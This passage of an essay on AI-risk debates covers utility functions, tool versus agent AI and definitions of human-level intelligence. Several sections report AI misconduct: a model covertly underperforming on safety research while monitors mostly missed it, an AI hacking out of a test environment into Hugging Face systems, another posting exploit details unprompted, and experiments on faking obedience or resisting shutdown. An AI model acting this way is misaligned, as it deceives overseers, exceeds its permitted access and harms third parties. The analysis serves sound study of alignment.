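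It is correct as a description of everyday use, and it counts against one part of the old picture. Language models are also much more like Loosemore's swarm than his logical machine, since their units have no clear individual meanings and nobody writes their goals as a formula. He deserves some credit for saying that general intelligence would come from systems of that sort and that they would be less literal-minded. But these models became obliging because their developers trained them to follow instructions, not because they came to understand people better. Yudkowsky and Bensinger had said that somebody would have to do that training.

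The more worrying possibility is a model that understands an instruction, can carry it out, and quietly doesn't. OpenAI reported such a case in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its staff had seen the GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as AI capabilities research, and about 10% when OpenAI framed it as safety research. The model's output didn't mention the weaker performance, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

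If the framing caused the gap, the model had registered what the work was for and could have done better, so the first claim would hold in this case and the third would fail. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and said that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. This differs from a smiley-face failure, since an AI that holds back because it disapproves of the work is neither being literal nor indifferent to what people meant. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so a capable model need not behave this way.

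Results like these can't show how a model would behave if it had the power to get its way. Yudkowsky had said in 2003 that a badly aimed AI would appear to work until it had that power, so both sides expect good behaviour now. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) complained that there was no standard argument to answer, and its title makes the stronger complaint that no evidence could count against one. But Yudkowsky's forecast does imply that a model behaving well only until it gains power should behave worse when it doesn't suspect it is being tested, and this can be checked.

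## Whether an intelligent system must have goals of its own

An AI that behaves well only until it gains power must have goals that outlast its current task, and some people doubted that an intelligent machine needed such goals. In October 2008, after Yudkowsky had defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization, a reader asked him whether an intelligent system had to have its own preferences. The reader imagined a machine that spends time with a user, works out what the user wants and how the world works, and then describes a nearly ideal plan. The reader would have called this machine intelligent, although it doesn't steer the future towards any target. The reader also asked whether Deep Blue would stop being intelligent at chess if nobody moved the pieces for it.

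Most of the answers were about Deep Blue. One person asked how anyone could tell a chess computer with no way of acting from a heavy metal box, and another joked about living near a tree that played excellent chess but couldn't communicate. They were right that we can't judge a machine that produces no output, but a printed plan is output. One person accepted that the adviser could be intelligent, but said it would be more so if it depended less on people.

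People worried about risk needed to know whether anyone could build a machine that planned as well as the adviser and only gave advice, and whether its owners would keep it limited to advice. Whether to call the adviser "intelligent" is a question about the meaning of the word.

### Roko's alternating machine

A month earlier, a commenter called Roko had raised three objections under *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an essay about how Yudkowsky came to see minds as processes that steer the future. The essay describes a machine that predicts the results of its possible actions and gives each result a numerical score using a "utility function". Such a machine, called an expected-utility maximizer, picks the action with the highest average score. If it values one outcome at 10 and another at 0, an even chance of either is worth 5, so it prefers that gamble to a guaranteed outcome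 worth 4.

Roko objected that not every mind works like this, citing Roko's own as an example. Roko had also seen no evidence that minds which rewrite themselves become maximizers. Even if the formula is simple to write down, that is no reason to build the machine, especially if human values don't fit the formula.

Another commenter challenged Roko to describe a mind that was not a utility maximizer. Roko replied with a toy universe that has only two states, A and B, and a program that outputs A, then B, and repeats forever. If the program valued one state more than the other, it should go to that state and stay there. If it valued them equally, alternating would be as good as anything else, so its values wouldn't explain why it alternates.

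A commenter whom Roko addressed as Shane, apparently Legg, asked why the machine couldn't give a value of 1 to alternating and 0 to everything else. Somebody then wrote this out as a formula. It splits the history into pairs of steps and gives two points to a pair with both letters in the right place, and one point to a pair with only one letter right. The formula had the letters the wrong way round, so a history that started with A and alternated would have scored nothing. With the letters swapped, three histories of six steps score as follows:

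| History | Points for each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|
| ABABAB | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |
| AAAAAA | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| BABABA | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Roko's program gets the highest possible score, so by this standard it is a maximizer after all. Roko answered that the objection was to utility functions that score the state of the universe at a single moment. If people may score whole histories, every agent trivially counts as a maximizer, because they can always give the top score to whatever the agent did.

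Others replied that the standard theories do assign scores to whole histories. Someone who values pleasure, for example, can't value a single instant, because pleasure takes time. They were right about the theories, but Roko was also right that calling something a maximizer is uninformative without some limit on the scores. Yudkowsky didn't disagree with Roko about human minds. He answered that humans in particular "are hacks", and that he had thought it obvious he didn't regard them as expected-utility maximizers.

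Two other people in the thread did make forecasts. One expected the first AI to be "a mass of hacks that work", full of old code that was hard to remove, which would make it prone to errors and less likely to improve explosively. The other expected AIs to get steadily closer to the ideal maximizer, partly because "Irrational AIs that run about in circles will sell poorly".

### One utility function, two machines

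Roko's point matters for risk because people hoped to infer that every intelligent machine would resist being switched off. Omohundro had argued that AIs with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, since a machine that is switched off can do little to achieve its goals. If every intelligent machine maximizes some utility function, his argument might seem to apply to all of them.

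A utility function can describe a system's behavior even if the system doesn't have goals of its own. Suppose two machines both alternate between A and B. One runs Roko's program, and the other plans how to produce as many alternations as it can. While nobody interferes, they behave identically, and the same utility function describes both. If somebody tries to unplug them, the first keeps alternating until the power stops, but the second may try to prevent the shutdown because it would end the alternations.

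An observer can still insist that the first machine is a maximizer by deciding, after the fact, that it most valued alternating until a quarter past three and then losing power. But a description that fits either response to being unplugged can't help anyone predict which one they will get. As Yudkowsky told Hanson that autumn, the predictions have to be made before the outcome is known.

### The coherence debate of 2018

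The problem came back ten years later in a debate about "coherence arguments", which are meant to show that a sufficiently intelligent agent must act like an expected-utility maximizer. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. They will trade an apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for an apple, and end up where they started but three pennies poorer. A superintelligence presumably wouldn't make such trades. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern also proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility. Many readers concluded that a superintelligence would be a maximizer and therefore dangerous.

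Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepted that a superintelligence would look to us like a maximizer, but argued that so does everything else. For any agent at all, we can define a utility function U over each action *a* and the history *h* that came before it:

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

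Any agent's behavior can be described as maximizing a utility function U that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does at each step and less to anything else it could have done. A robot that constantly twitches perfectly maximizes its own version of U, and so does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Nobody can trick either of them into a series of trades that is sure to lose money, but neither seems to be trying to achieve anything.

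A researcher who had earlier helped publish the same construction pointed out a gap. If the agent's usual action at step three would end the run, an agent that was really trying to earn points could do something else once, lose one point and go on to earn many more. To close the gap, the function has to give no points at any step after the first departure. Shah agreed and said he had assumed a run that never ends.

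Shah also answered the objection that a twitching robot isn't intelligent. The robot might contain a part that predicts the future very accurately but has no influence on the motors. Anyone who still refuses to call it intelligent has included having goals in the definition of intelligence. In that case, Shah would argue that people may not want to build superintelligent AI, since they could build something equally useful and less risky instead. Shah agreed that nobody would build the twitching robot, but noted that this is a fact about people and can't be deduced from the robot's intelligence.

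Several replies tried to restore the connection between coherence and goals. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, called Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed an important link between the two. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, treated coherence as a pressure. A system that has some goals achieves them better if it stops working against itself, so it should drift towards pursuing them consistently. This is plausible, but it applies only to systems that already have goals. Others had cited coherence theorems to show that an agent that isn't a maximizer is liable to choose a strategy when a better one is available. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) objected that no theorem proves this.

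As in 2008, part of the debate was about who had claimed what. One reviewer thought Yudkowsky had meant only that *if* an agent is goal-directed, it should maximize expected utility. Shah replied that readers got the stronger impression whether or not Yudkowsky had meant it.

An exchange under Shah's post in 2026 made more progress. A defender of the original argument pointed out that developers grade an AI in training by outcomes. An AI that ran in circles would get poor grades, so training would remove strange preferences for histories that go in circles. Another commenter answered that the case for danger has two steps. It must first explain why an AI will care about outcomes, and then it can conclude that a very capable one will protect itself and gather resources. Training by outcomes is a good explanation for the first step, but it is a fact about how companies build AI and doesn't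 follow from the theorems.

This debate did not stall by the standard used for the mailing lists. Shah later wrote that reinforcement learning with large neural networks seemed more likely to lead to AGI than it had in 2018, and that this made goal-directed AI seem more likely too.

### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky had approached the same question by considering ordinary software. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, which rates charities, and people had repeatedly asked it to rate Yudkowsky's institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the institute, partly because he said it ignored the difference between a "tool" and an "agent".

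His example of a tool was Google Maps. It considers possible routes, scores them and displays the best one, and the user may take it or not. Karnofsky described the two kinds of program as pairs of instructions:

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action would maximize a chosen quantity, given the data | The same |
| Step 2 | Show the user the action, its likely effects and the alternatives | Carry out the action |

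Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to bring anything about, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. He thought this should be the "default picture" of AGI, because practically all software could run this way. He complained that the institute's writings simply assumed that an AGI would be an agent. When he asked for an argument, people often sent him to a paper by Omohundro, which defines an artificial intelligence in its introduction as a system that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". Karnofsky observed that this definition already contained the premise he disputed.

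In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) argued, without defending the definition, that the tool would be much harder to build safely than it sounded. Karnofsky's sketch of the program checked every possible action, which no computer can do in a complicated world. A real planner has to invent shortcuts. Computer scientists needed about thirty years of mathematics and programming before they could solve any Rubik's Cube in at most twenty moves, so a machine that outplans humanity would have to do original research of that kind.

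The second step, explaining the result to the user, was a bigger problem. If someone asks Deep Blue why a move is good, the true answer is a search through billions of positions, so an AI needs some way to choose what to tell the user. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a LessWrong commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers, with 99.999% confidence, that the patient will soon die of it. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the disease is gone at no cost and the prediction that the patient would die soon has come true. The machine only printed a sentence, but it chose that sentence for its effect on the reader. Yudkowsky concluded that "Just make suggestions" was "just more English".

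Karnofsky answered in the comments that the display could use a fixed procedure with no utility function. He suggested a version of AIXI that would print its plan and answer questions about it, while people kept adjusting the program until the plan looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts its own sense data with a vast mixture of programs, and nobody would know what those programs represented. AIXI could therefore aim only at getting certain sense data, not at a state of the outside world. He also doubted that a fixed procedure could make a superhuman plan understandable without considering how people would react to each explanation. This was a real disagreement about machines, and people could test it on systems weaker than AIXI.

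A LessWrong reader asked what the difference between a tool and an agent would be if people tabooed both words. Without those words, Karnofsky's position comes down to three forecasts. He expected capable AI to arrive first as software that displays its answers. He expected people to let it act without review only gradually, after tests had shown that this was safe. He also expected the displayed answers to be free of manipulation. Yudkowsky disputed the first forecast by listing programs that never ask permission, such as the ones that adjust a car's fuel mix, run factory robots or trade shares in microseconds. He thought human advice usually isn't worth the trouble of getting it, which also counts against the second. He used his story about the patient to dispute the third.

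### How developers turned predictors into agents

In April 2023 *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* asked LessWrong readers which side had been right. The post quoted a later forecast by the writer Gwern that AIs that only compute and advise would be less intelligent and less valuable than AIs that act for themselves. One answer gave Karnofsky credit for his prediction. A reader on another forum judged both sides fairly wrong, because they thought language models were far more general than the tool camp had expected and yet "extremely non-agentic". The reader admitted to having assumed that so much ability would require agency.

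At that time the evidence favoured Karnofsky's first forecast. Developers had trained GPT-4 mainly to predict text, and it could write programs and explain plans without pursuing anything after the conversation ended. GPT-4 was a capable adviser with no evident lasting aims, which also answers the question from October 2008. A participant in the 2023 discussion *GPT as an intelligence forklift* agreed that training on prediction mostly produces intelligence without agency, but added that people can easily turn the result into an agent and have competitive reasons to do so.

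AutoGPT, a program that appeared that spring, showed how little it takes:

1. The program gives the language model a goal in plain words and a list of permitted actions, such as searching the web or running code.
2. The model writes down the next action.
3. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the text.
4. The model reads the longer text and writes another action, and they continue until the model reports that it has finished.

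Karnofsky argued that AGI could run as a tool because choosing an action is separable from carrying it out. For the same reason, anyone with a good tool can quickly turn it into an agent by having it carry out the action it chooses instead of showing that action to a user.

The early agents often got lost or repeated themselves, and developers then changed the training as well. Prediction grades a model on each word regardless of where the text leads, while reinforcement learning on whole tasks grades it on whether the program ran or the problem got solved. This gives the model the reason to care about outcomes that the commenter of 2026 had asked for. Companies now sell agents that write, run and correct software for hours at a time. But people still had a hand in most code changes at Google DeepMind in October 2026, so much of this work falls somewhere between Karnofsky's two columns.

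His second forecast has proved less accurate. In 2026 OpenAI reported that an AI had hacked its way out of a supposedly secure test environment to the open internet, and then into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had decided, after careful testing, to let it do that. *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) calls the incident a textbook example of an AI "pursuing task-success-based goals in unintended ways". Omohundro's argument fits the case quite well, because the AI gained access that was useful for the task.

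Neither man described exactly how the third forecast failed. Karnofsky wanted a fixed procedure for displaying answers, but a language model composes its own answers, and developers train it partly on which ones people rate highly. Such training can reward flattery as well as accuracy. This resembles Yudkowsky's warning about a machine that chooses its words for their effect on the user, although flattery is a much milder failure than the one in his story.

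### Whether models keep the same goals from one task to the next

The early debates were about goals that a system would carry from one situation to another and protect if somebody tried to change them. A model that works hard at a task may have no such goals. If the next user asks it for the opposite, it will usually work just as hard.

GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety research, which is some evidence that it had a preference nobody put in its instructions. But it still completed more than 60% as much of that work as it did of matched tasks framed as capabilities research. A model determined to block safety research would presumably have done less, unless it was also trying to avoid detection. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no such gap, so the preference seems to come from how OpenAI trained Astra rather than from intelligence itself.

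Other behaviour is hard to explain by any goal. *The Hugging Face Incident* mentions another case, in which Anthropic's Mythos model reached the open internet and then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites. It was apparently demonstrating its success, but the article says it is unclear what was going on. One can now write a utility function that rewards such posts, but nobody seems to have predicted them from one.

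Some observers doubt that today's models have lasting goals. One describes them as collections of habits that different contexts trigger. Another thinks a model takes on the preferences of whatever character it plays, and that these preferences are weak. A third pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, seemed to meet the conditions under which Yudkowsky's colleagues expected an AI to resist being replaced. This critic asked whether anyone would predict that the model would hack into Anthropic to prevent its retirement. The critic knew of experiments in which models had appeared to fake obedience or resist being shut down, but thought the results had other explanations.

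Researchers could test this with the method that separates Roko's program from the planner. They would watch a model in one set of tasks, write down the goal they think it has, and use that goal to predict its choices in new tasks, including some where pursuing the goal means disobeying the user or scoring lower with the grader. They would also make predictions from the user's instructions alone. If the predictions based on the goal were no better, they would have little reason to say the model had that goal.

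## Human level as a threshold

People who feared a machine with its own goals also wanted to know when it might arrive, and usually asked when AI would reach "human level". A forecast needs some such event, since two people who bet on the year 2040 have to agree beforehand what would settle the bet. Human level also mattered to the argument about danger, because Good expected the intelligence explosion to start once a machine could outdo people at designing machines. But when a LessWrong member asked AI researchers when AI would reach human level, several replied that the question made no sense.

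### The experts who would not name a year

Alexander Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu, sent researchers a list of questions about AI risk and published their answers from 2011 to 2013 (Gyrodiot, 2020, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*). He had no fixed rule for choosing people. He wrote to researchers with many citations or a good reputation, people listed on Wikipedia, authors he found by searching for terms such as "AIXI", and anyone readers suggested. In his e-mail, reprinted in *Interview series on risks from AI*, he said that he was not a journalist and wanted an informal interview for a community blog. The first person he wrote to, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, never answered. We therefore can't use the replies to estimate how common any view was.

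In the early interviews, Kruel asked by what years the chance of "roughly human-level machine intelligence" would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, assuming no war or disaster got in the way. Brandon Rohrer, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, answered 2032, 2052 and 2072. Pat Hayes, a past president of the main American society for AI, replied in the same interview that the question had no answer. He wrote that AI systems had long been superhuman in some ways and subhuman, or simply non-human, in others. In his view, intelligence, unlike sea level, has too many parts to measure on a single scale.

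Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, quoted Hayes and two other AI scientists with similar views in MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013). William Uther did not think "human level AGI" was well defined, and Alan Bundy did not think the concept was "well formed". Uther wrote in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* that the question assumed intelligence was one-dimensional. He pointed out that machines already beat the best people at chess and drove about as well as people did, but no robot could clean up a child's messy bedroom. He also asked whether a machine that needed twenty years of training to match a 20-year-old would count as human-level before the training or only afterward.

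These experts still had expectations about machines. Hayes thought self-driving cars would probably become far better drivers than any human, gave badly made AI zero chance of causing human extinction, and imagined a superintelligent machine that answered questions and had no ambitions. Bundy (2016), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, argued that the danger came from machines that were too dumb, and that they threatened individuals rather than humanity. Yudkowsky would have disputed all of these claims except perhaps the one about cars, and a better definition of "human level" would not have resolved those disagreements.

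In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, by Alexander Kruel (XiXiDu), Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, agreed that intelligence had many components, but replaced Kruel's question with one he could answer: when will AI be able to do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people do? He gave a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100.

After readers told Kruel that "human-level" was causing trouble, he changed the question to ask about AI "roughly as good as humans" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and later added "(or better, perhaps unevenly)". One reader thought the answers improved a lot, but they still didn't converge. Loosemore gave a 50% chance by 2020, Wang and the writer J. Storrs Hall by 2030, and Kevin Korb, who taught machine learning, by 2200. Some of this spread may still have come from the wording, since Wang took "as good as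 humans" to mean working on roughly the same principles, which need not produce the same abilities. Even so, a gap of 180 years suggests that the respondents would have disagreed widely even if they had all read the question the same way.

### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser answered the sceptics with the history of the self-driving car. People had talked about such cars since the 1930s without settling what counted as one, such as whether a car that followed a cable buried in the road would qualify. In 1995 a car crossed the United States and drove itself for 98.2% of the trip. By 2013 Google's cars had covered more than 500,000 miles under computer control without an accident, but still had difficulty with snow and some merges. Engineers made progress throughout, and Muehlhauser was glad that nobody had waited for a precise definition before discussing the subject seriously. He thought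 the same should apply to AGI, as long as the term was informative.

This is a good answer to the complaint that "human-level" is imprecise, but a weaker one to Hayes's objection that there was no single level to reach. A car has one main job, so engineers could measure their progress by counting accidents and miles. Muehlhauser admitted in a footnote that AI researchers had many precise measures too, but that it was hard to know how much each advance contributed to AGI. He had largely stopped saying "human-level" because he had learned that many researchers disliked the phrase but didn't mind distinguishing narrow from general intelligence.

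People trying to build AGI had the same difficulty. A group of them met in Tennessee in 2009 to draw up a roadmap, but they had neither a clear starting point nor an agreed destination (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*). They adopted Nilsson's goal of automating most paid work because it was the best they could agree on.

Two months after his first post, Muehlhauser listed four possible tests for AGI in MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), in what he thought was increasing order of difficulty. The tests were passing for human in conversation, making coffee in an unfamiliar house, earning a university degree, and doing economically important jobs. He leaned towards the last but expected to change his mind, since earlier markers had failed. For example, Good wrote in 1976 that a grandmaster-level chess program would bring us "within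 an ace" of ultra-intelligence, and by 2013 machines had been beating the best players for about fifteen years.

### Turing's test

The Turing test measures only how well a machine can imitate a person in conversation. When Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, he predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes.

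Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this test for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Students and paid online volunteers chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then said which was the person. When Jones and Bergen told GPT-4.5 to play a young, introverted character who used internet slang, participants chose it as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they chose the real person. Without a character to play, the same model was chosen only 36% of the time, although its knowledge was the same. ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, was chosen 23% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o.

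GPT-4.5 passed, and even its score of 36% beat Turing's forecast. But Muehlhauser had used the conditions for a prize that Hugh Loebner offered. To win it, a program had to fool half the judges for thirty minutes and also interpret sound and pictures. GPT-4.5's five-minute text test didn't meet those conditions. Forecasters had also tightened the rules. In a comment on *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions*, Barnett replaced his own published criteria for AGI with a more detailed set that specified the instructions for judges in a Turing test.

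Changing the character GPT-4.5 played doubled its score on the Turing test, so the test depends heavily on acting. We can learn little from it about whether a machine could do a job or earn a degree.

### The online student

Goertzel had mentioned grades at online universities in his quarrel with Loosemore, and *AGI Intelligence Testing* (Goertzel, 2008) turned the idea into a formal proposal called "Online School Tests". Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) also described a robot that would attend university, where teachers would judge it exactly as they judged human students. Such tests measure whether a machine can learn and apply many subjects at the level of an educated adult.

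Peter Scarfe and colleagues came close to running the online version at the University of Reading, in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024). They submitted answers written by GPT-4 under the names of 33 invented students, across five modules of a psychology degree, without telling the markers. The markers did not flag 94% of the submissions and on average gave them higher grades than real students got. GPT-4 did worse in the final-year module, where the questions required more abstract reasoning.

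In *When AI can pass all online courses at all universities*, Robbins now expects Anthropic's Claude to do very well in any self-paced online course with little human contact. Claude is at a disadvantage where teachers consider a student's effort, improvement and presence in the classroom. By this standard, AI has passed the coursework part of Goertzel's test, but not the part that requires a robot to attend a seminar.

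The first machines able to earn a degree online could not also hold down a graduate's job, though somebody in 2007 might have expected them to. Davis explains in a chapter for the OECD that the designers of human tests wanted to tell one person from another, so they took for granted the abilities that all test-takers share. An employer can assume that a graduate with a good degree will remember on Tuesday what a manager said on Monday, but can't assume this about a language model with the same grades.

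### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson published his test in 2005. As quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, he proposed to measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably, whether or not employers replaced anyone. In lecture slides from 2008, his examples included a receptionist, a financial examiner, a computer programmer, a housekeeping cleaner and a roofer's helper. No program that only handles text could pass, since the last two jobs are mainly physical.

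The fraction of jobs that machines can do also depends on how people count jobs. One of Kruel's readers pointed out that if holding a door open is a job, existing computers might already be able to do it while switched off. Another asked whether a job done by one person should count as much as one that employs millions. The list of jobs also changes if machines take over some jobs and people move to others.

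The Remote Labor Index, a study by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, is a partial version of the test. It gave AI systems projects such as animating a product in 3D, transcribing music and coding a web game. The Washington Post (2026) reported in January that the best system, among models from 2025, had completed only 2.5% of them successfully. But researchers at MIT estimated that by 2029 most models would manage between 80% and 95% of text-based work tasks at a "minimally sufficient" standard, and that success rates had been rising by up to 11 percentage points a year, according to Fortune (2026).

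The two findings are more compatible than they look, because a project contains many tasks. If a model does each of ten steps acceptably 90% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it will finish the project only 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>). With thirty steps, it will finish about 4% of the time. Clients also expect more than minimally sufficient work.

More recent models still fall short of a good employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.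 But two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, so AI passes Nilsson's test for some parts of some jobs, though not the test as a whole.

### Abilities in the wrong order

Muehlhauser's order of difficulty turned out to be wrong. GPT-4 was getting good marks for university work when no robot could reliably make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Adams and colleagues had ordered their milestones by a child's development from birth to adulthood, which suggests that a machine would acquire a toddler's skills before a student's. But language models could write essays on Shakespeare before any robot could tidy the bedroom in Uther's example. One of Kruel's anonymous experts had doubted that human-level AI would ever be a single event, and had predicted a series of human-level abilities instead.

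Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, but any one model can still be excellent at some things and hopeless at others. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure this unevenness in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), which defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They drew on a widely used psychological theory that divides human thinking into broad abilities. They chose ten areas, worth up to 10 points each, and tested models with tasks adapted from those that psychologists give people. A score of 100 would mean AGI.

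| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled between the two models, which OpenAI released about two and a half years apart, but the score for storing new long-term memories stayed at zero. The scores for individual areas are more informative than the total. A model with full marks everywhere except memory would score 90, and Hendrycks and colleagues warned that it would still suffer from a kind of amnesia. Giving each area 10 points is also a choice. Someone hiring a translator cares little about speed at simple tasks, and someone worried about weapons cares more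 about scientific reasoning than about hearing. Legg and Hutter had faced the same problem in deciding how much each environment should count.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, had already replaced the single threshold with a grid. *Position* (2023), their paper on "levels of AGI", reviewed nine definitions and then rated systems separately on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "expert" one does better than 90% of them. This specifies which humans a system has to match, but not which tasks. In March 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly) announced another framework from the same company and a public competition to build the tests for it.

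### Whether AGI has already arrived

Experts can disagree enormously without disputing any result because there are so many standards to choose from. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* notes that some argue AGI is decades away and others that it is already here. Politics has since made the terms even less clear. A US executive order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter.

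In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues argued that it does. They said that people set conditions for machines that no human meets. We call a person generally intelligent without expecting perfection or mastery of every subject, and we judge by what the person can do. Language models can hold a conversation, solve very hard mathematics problems, write programs and help with research in many fields. Nobody would doubt the general intelligence of a person who did all that. Chen and colleagues added that a mind needn't resemble or surpass ours to qualify.

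The best reason to deny it is that these abilities don't yet add up to a competent colleague. Hendrycks and colleagues' results point to one possible cause, since a worker who can't form lasting memories can't learn a job by doing it. Epoch's results show that the shortfall remains in late 2026. *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, a letter from the start of the year, proposed a stricter test of this kind. The test would give a computer the tools of a remote worker without a webcam and pass it only if it did the work as well as a skilled human. The letter complained that businesses usually set a much lower bar when they say AGI is a few quarters away.

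Most of this dispute is about the word "general", which the two sides use for different amounts of breadth, much as LeCun and Hassabis did. Chen and colleagues could accept every number in the table and every grade Epoch gave, because they don't require a machine to be a good employee. Hendrycks could accept that models know more than any graduate.

Whether the gaps are minor is still an open factual question. If they are, ordinary additions such as saved notes and longer training on real projects should, within a few years, let models learn jobs and keep them for months without close supervision. If something basic is missing, benchmark scores should go on rising while models keep failing at long jobs that are new to them. Epoch's comparison of Astra and Fable slightly favours the second view, since the two models had nearly the same benchmark results but differed by 17 points on real tasks.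 But Fable's higher grade shows that developers can make models better at real work, so one round of testing can't settle the question.

People worried about danger don't need to settle what counts as human level first. Kruel had asked how quickly an AI with human-level abilities might improve itself to a vastly superhuman level, as if AI would reach human level at a single moment. Uther thought it much clearer to ask about automated science, and that question better suits machines with uneven abilities. A system might speed up AI research or break into computers while still lacking abilities that every adult has. The AI that hacked into Hugging Face did so in the same year that all six of Epoch's models fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

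## Whether the definitional arguments delayed or clarified alignment thinking

Researchers can study an AI that breaks into another company's computers without first deciding whether it has reached human-level intelligence. This raises the question of whether the earlier arguments over definitions helped or hindered alignment research at all.

The definitional arguments delayed alignment thinking only if people would otherwise have done useful work sooner, and they clarified it only if a later idea depended on them. We can't test either condition directly, but Yudkowsky left an unusually detailed account of how he changed his mind about superintelligence, and we can compare it with what he wrote at the time.

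### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In the 1990s Yudkowsky expected any sufficiently intelligent mind to find the right goals by itself. He explained how he came to believe this, and how he stopped, in a series of essays in September 2008.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's early belief that a superintelligence would be supremely ethical grew out of a disagreement over the meaning of "intelligence". In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls his parents telling him that wisdom and experience mattered more than intelligence. He decided that people who said this didn't understand intelligence. When somebody later objected that a superintelligence might not be moral, because being good takes wisdom, he thought they were making the same mistake. To him, intelligence obviously had a great deal to do with ethics.

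By 1997 Yudkowsky had an argument for building a superintelligence as fast as possible, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Suppose there is a 30% chance that life has meaning, in which case building a superintelligence is worth 10 points and not building one is worth 2. If life has no meaning, both are worth nothing. Building then averages 3 points and not building averages 0.6. Yudkowsky concluded that he could ignore the possibility that life was meaningless, since it added nothing to either total. If life did have a meaning, people had failed to find it, so they needed a superintelligence to find it for them.

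The flaw in the 10 points is that they depend on an assumption Yudkowsky never stated, that a machine that discovers what is right will also do it. He had also declined to define "intelligence" rigorously, partly because he had seen philosophers and AI researchers offer definitions that missed the point. In 2008 he called this lack of a rigorous definition an important part of the failure. That is some evidence that defining terms can help, though the word that misled him most was "right", which he took to mean something that would compel any mind to act.

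Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him that some people would prefer not to be killed by an AI even if life were meaningless. One of them was presumably Brian Atkins, whose money had started the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky felt he owed Atkins a project Atkins wouldn't regret, so he began working out how to write a backup morality into an AI. Having to think about what the code would do slowly made morality less mysterious to him. But he still treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he says he still wanted in 2001 to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money.

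In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky traces the decisive change in his thinking to a science-fiction story he was trying to write. The plot needed a physical effect, with no mind behind it, that would force events towards a particular outcome. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and he now saw that all three narrowed the future to a small range of possible outcomes.

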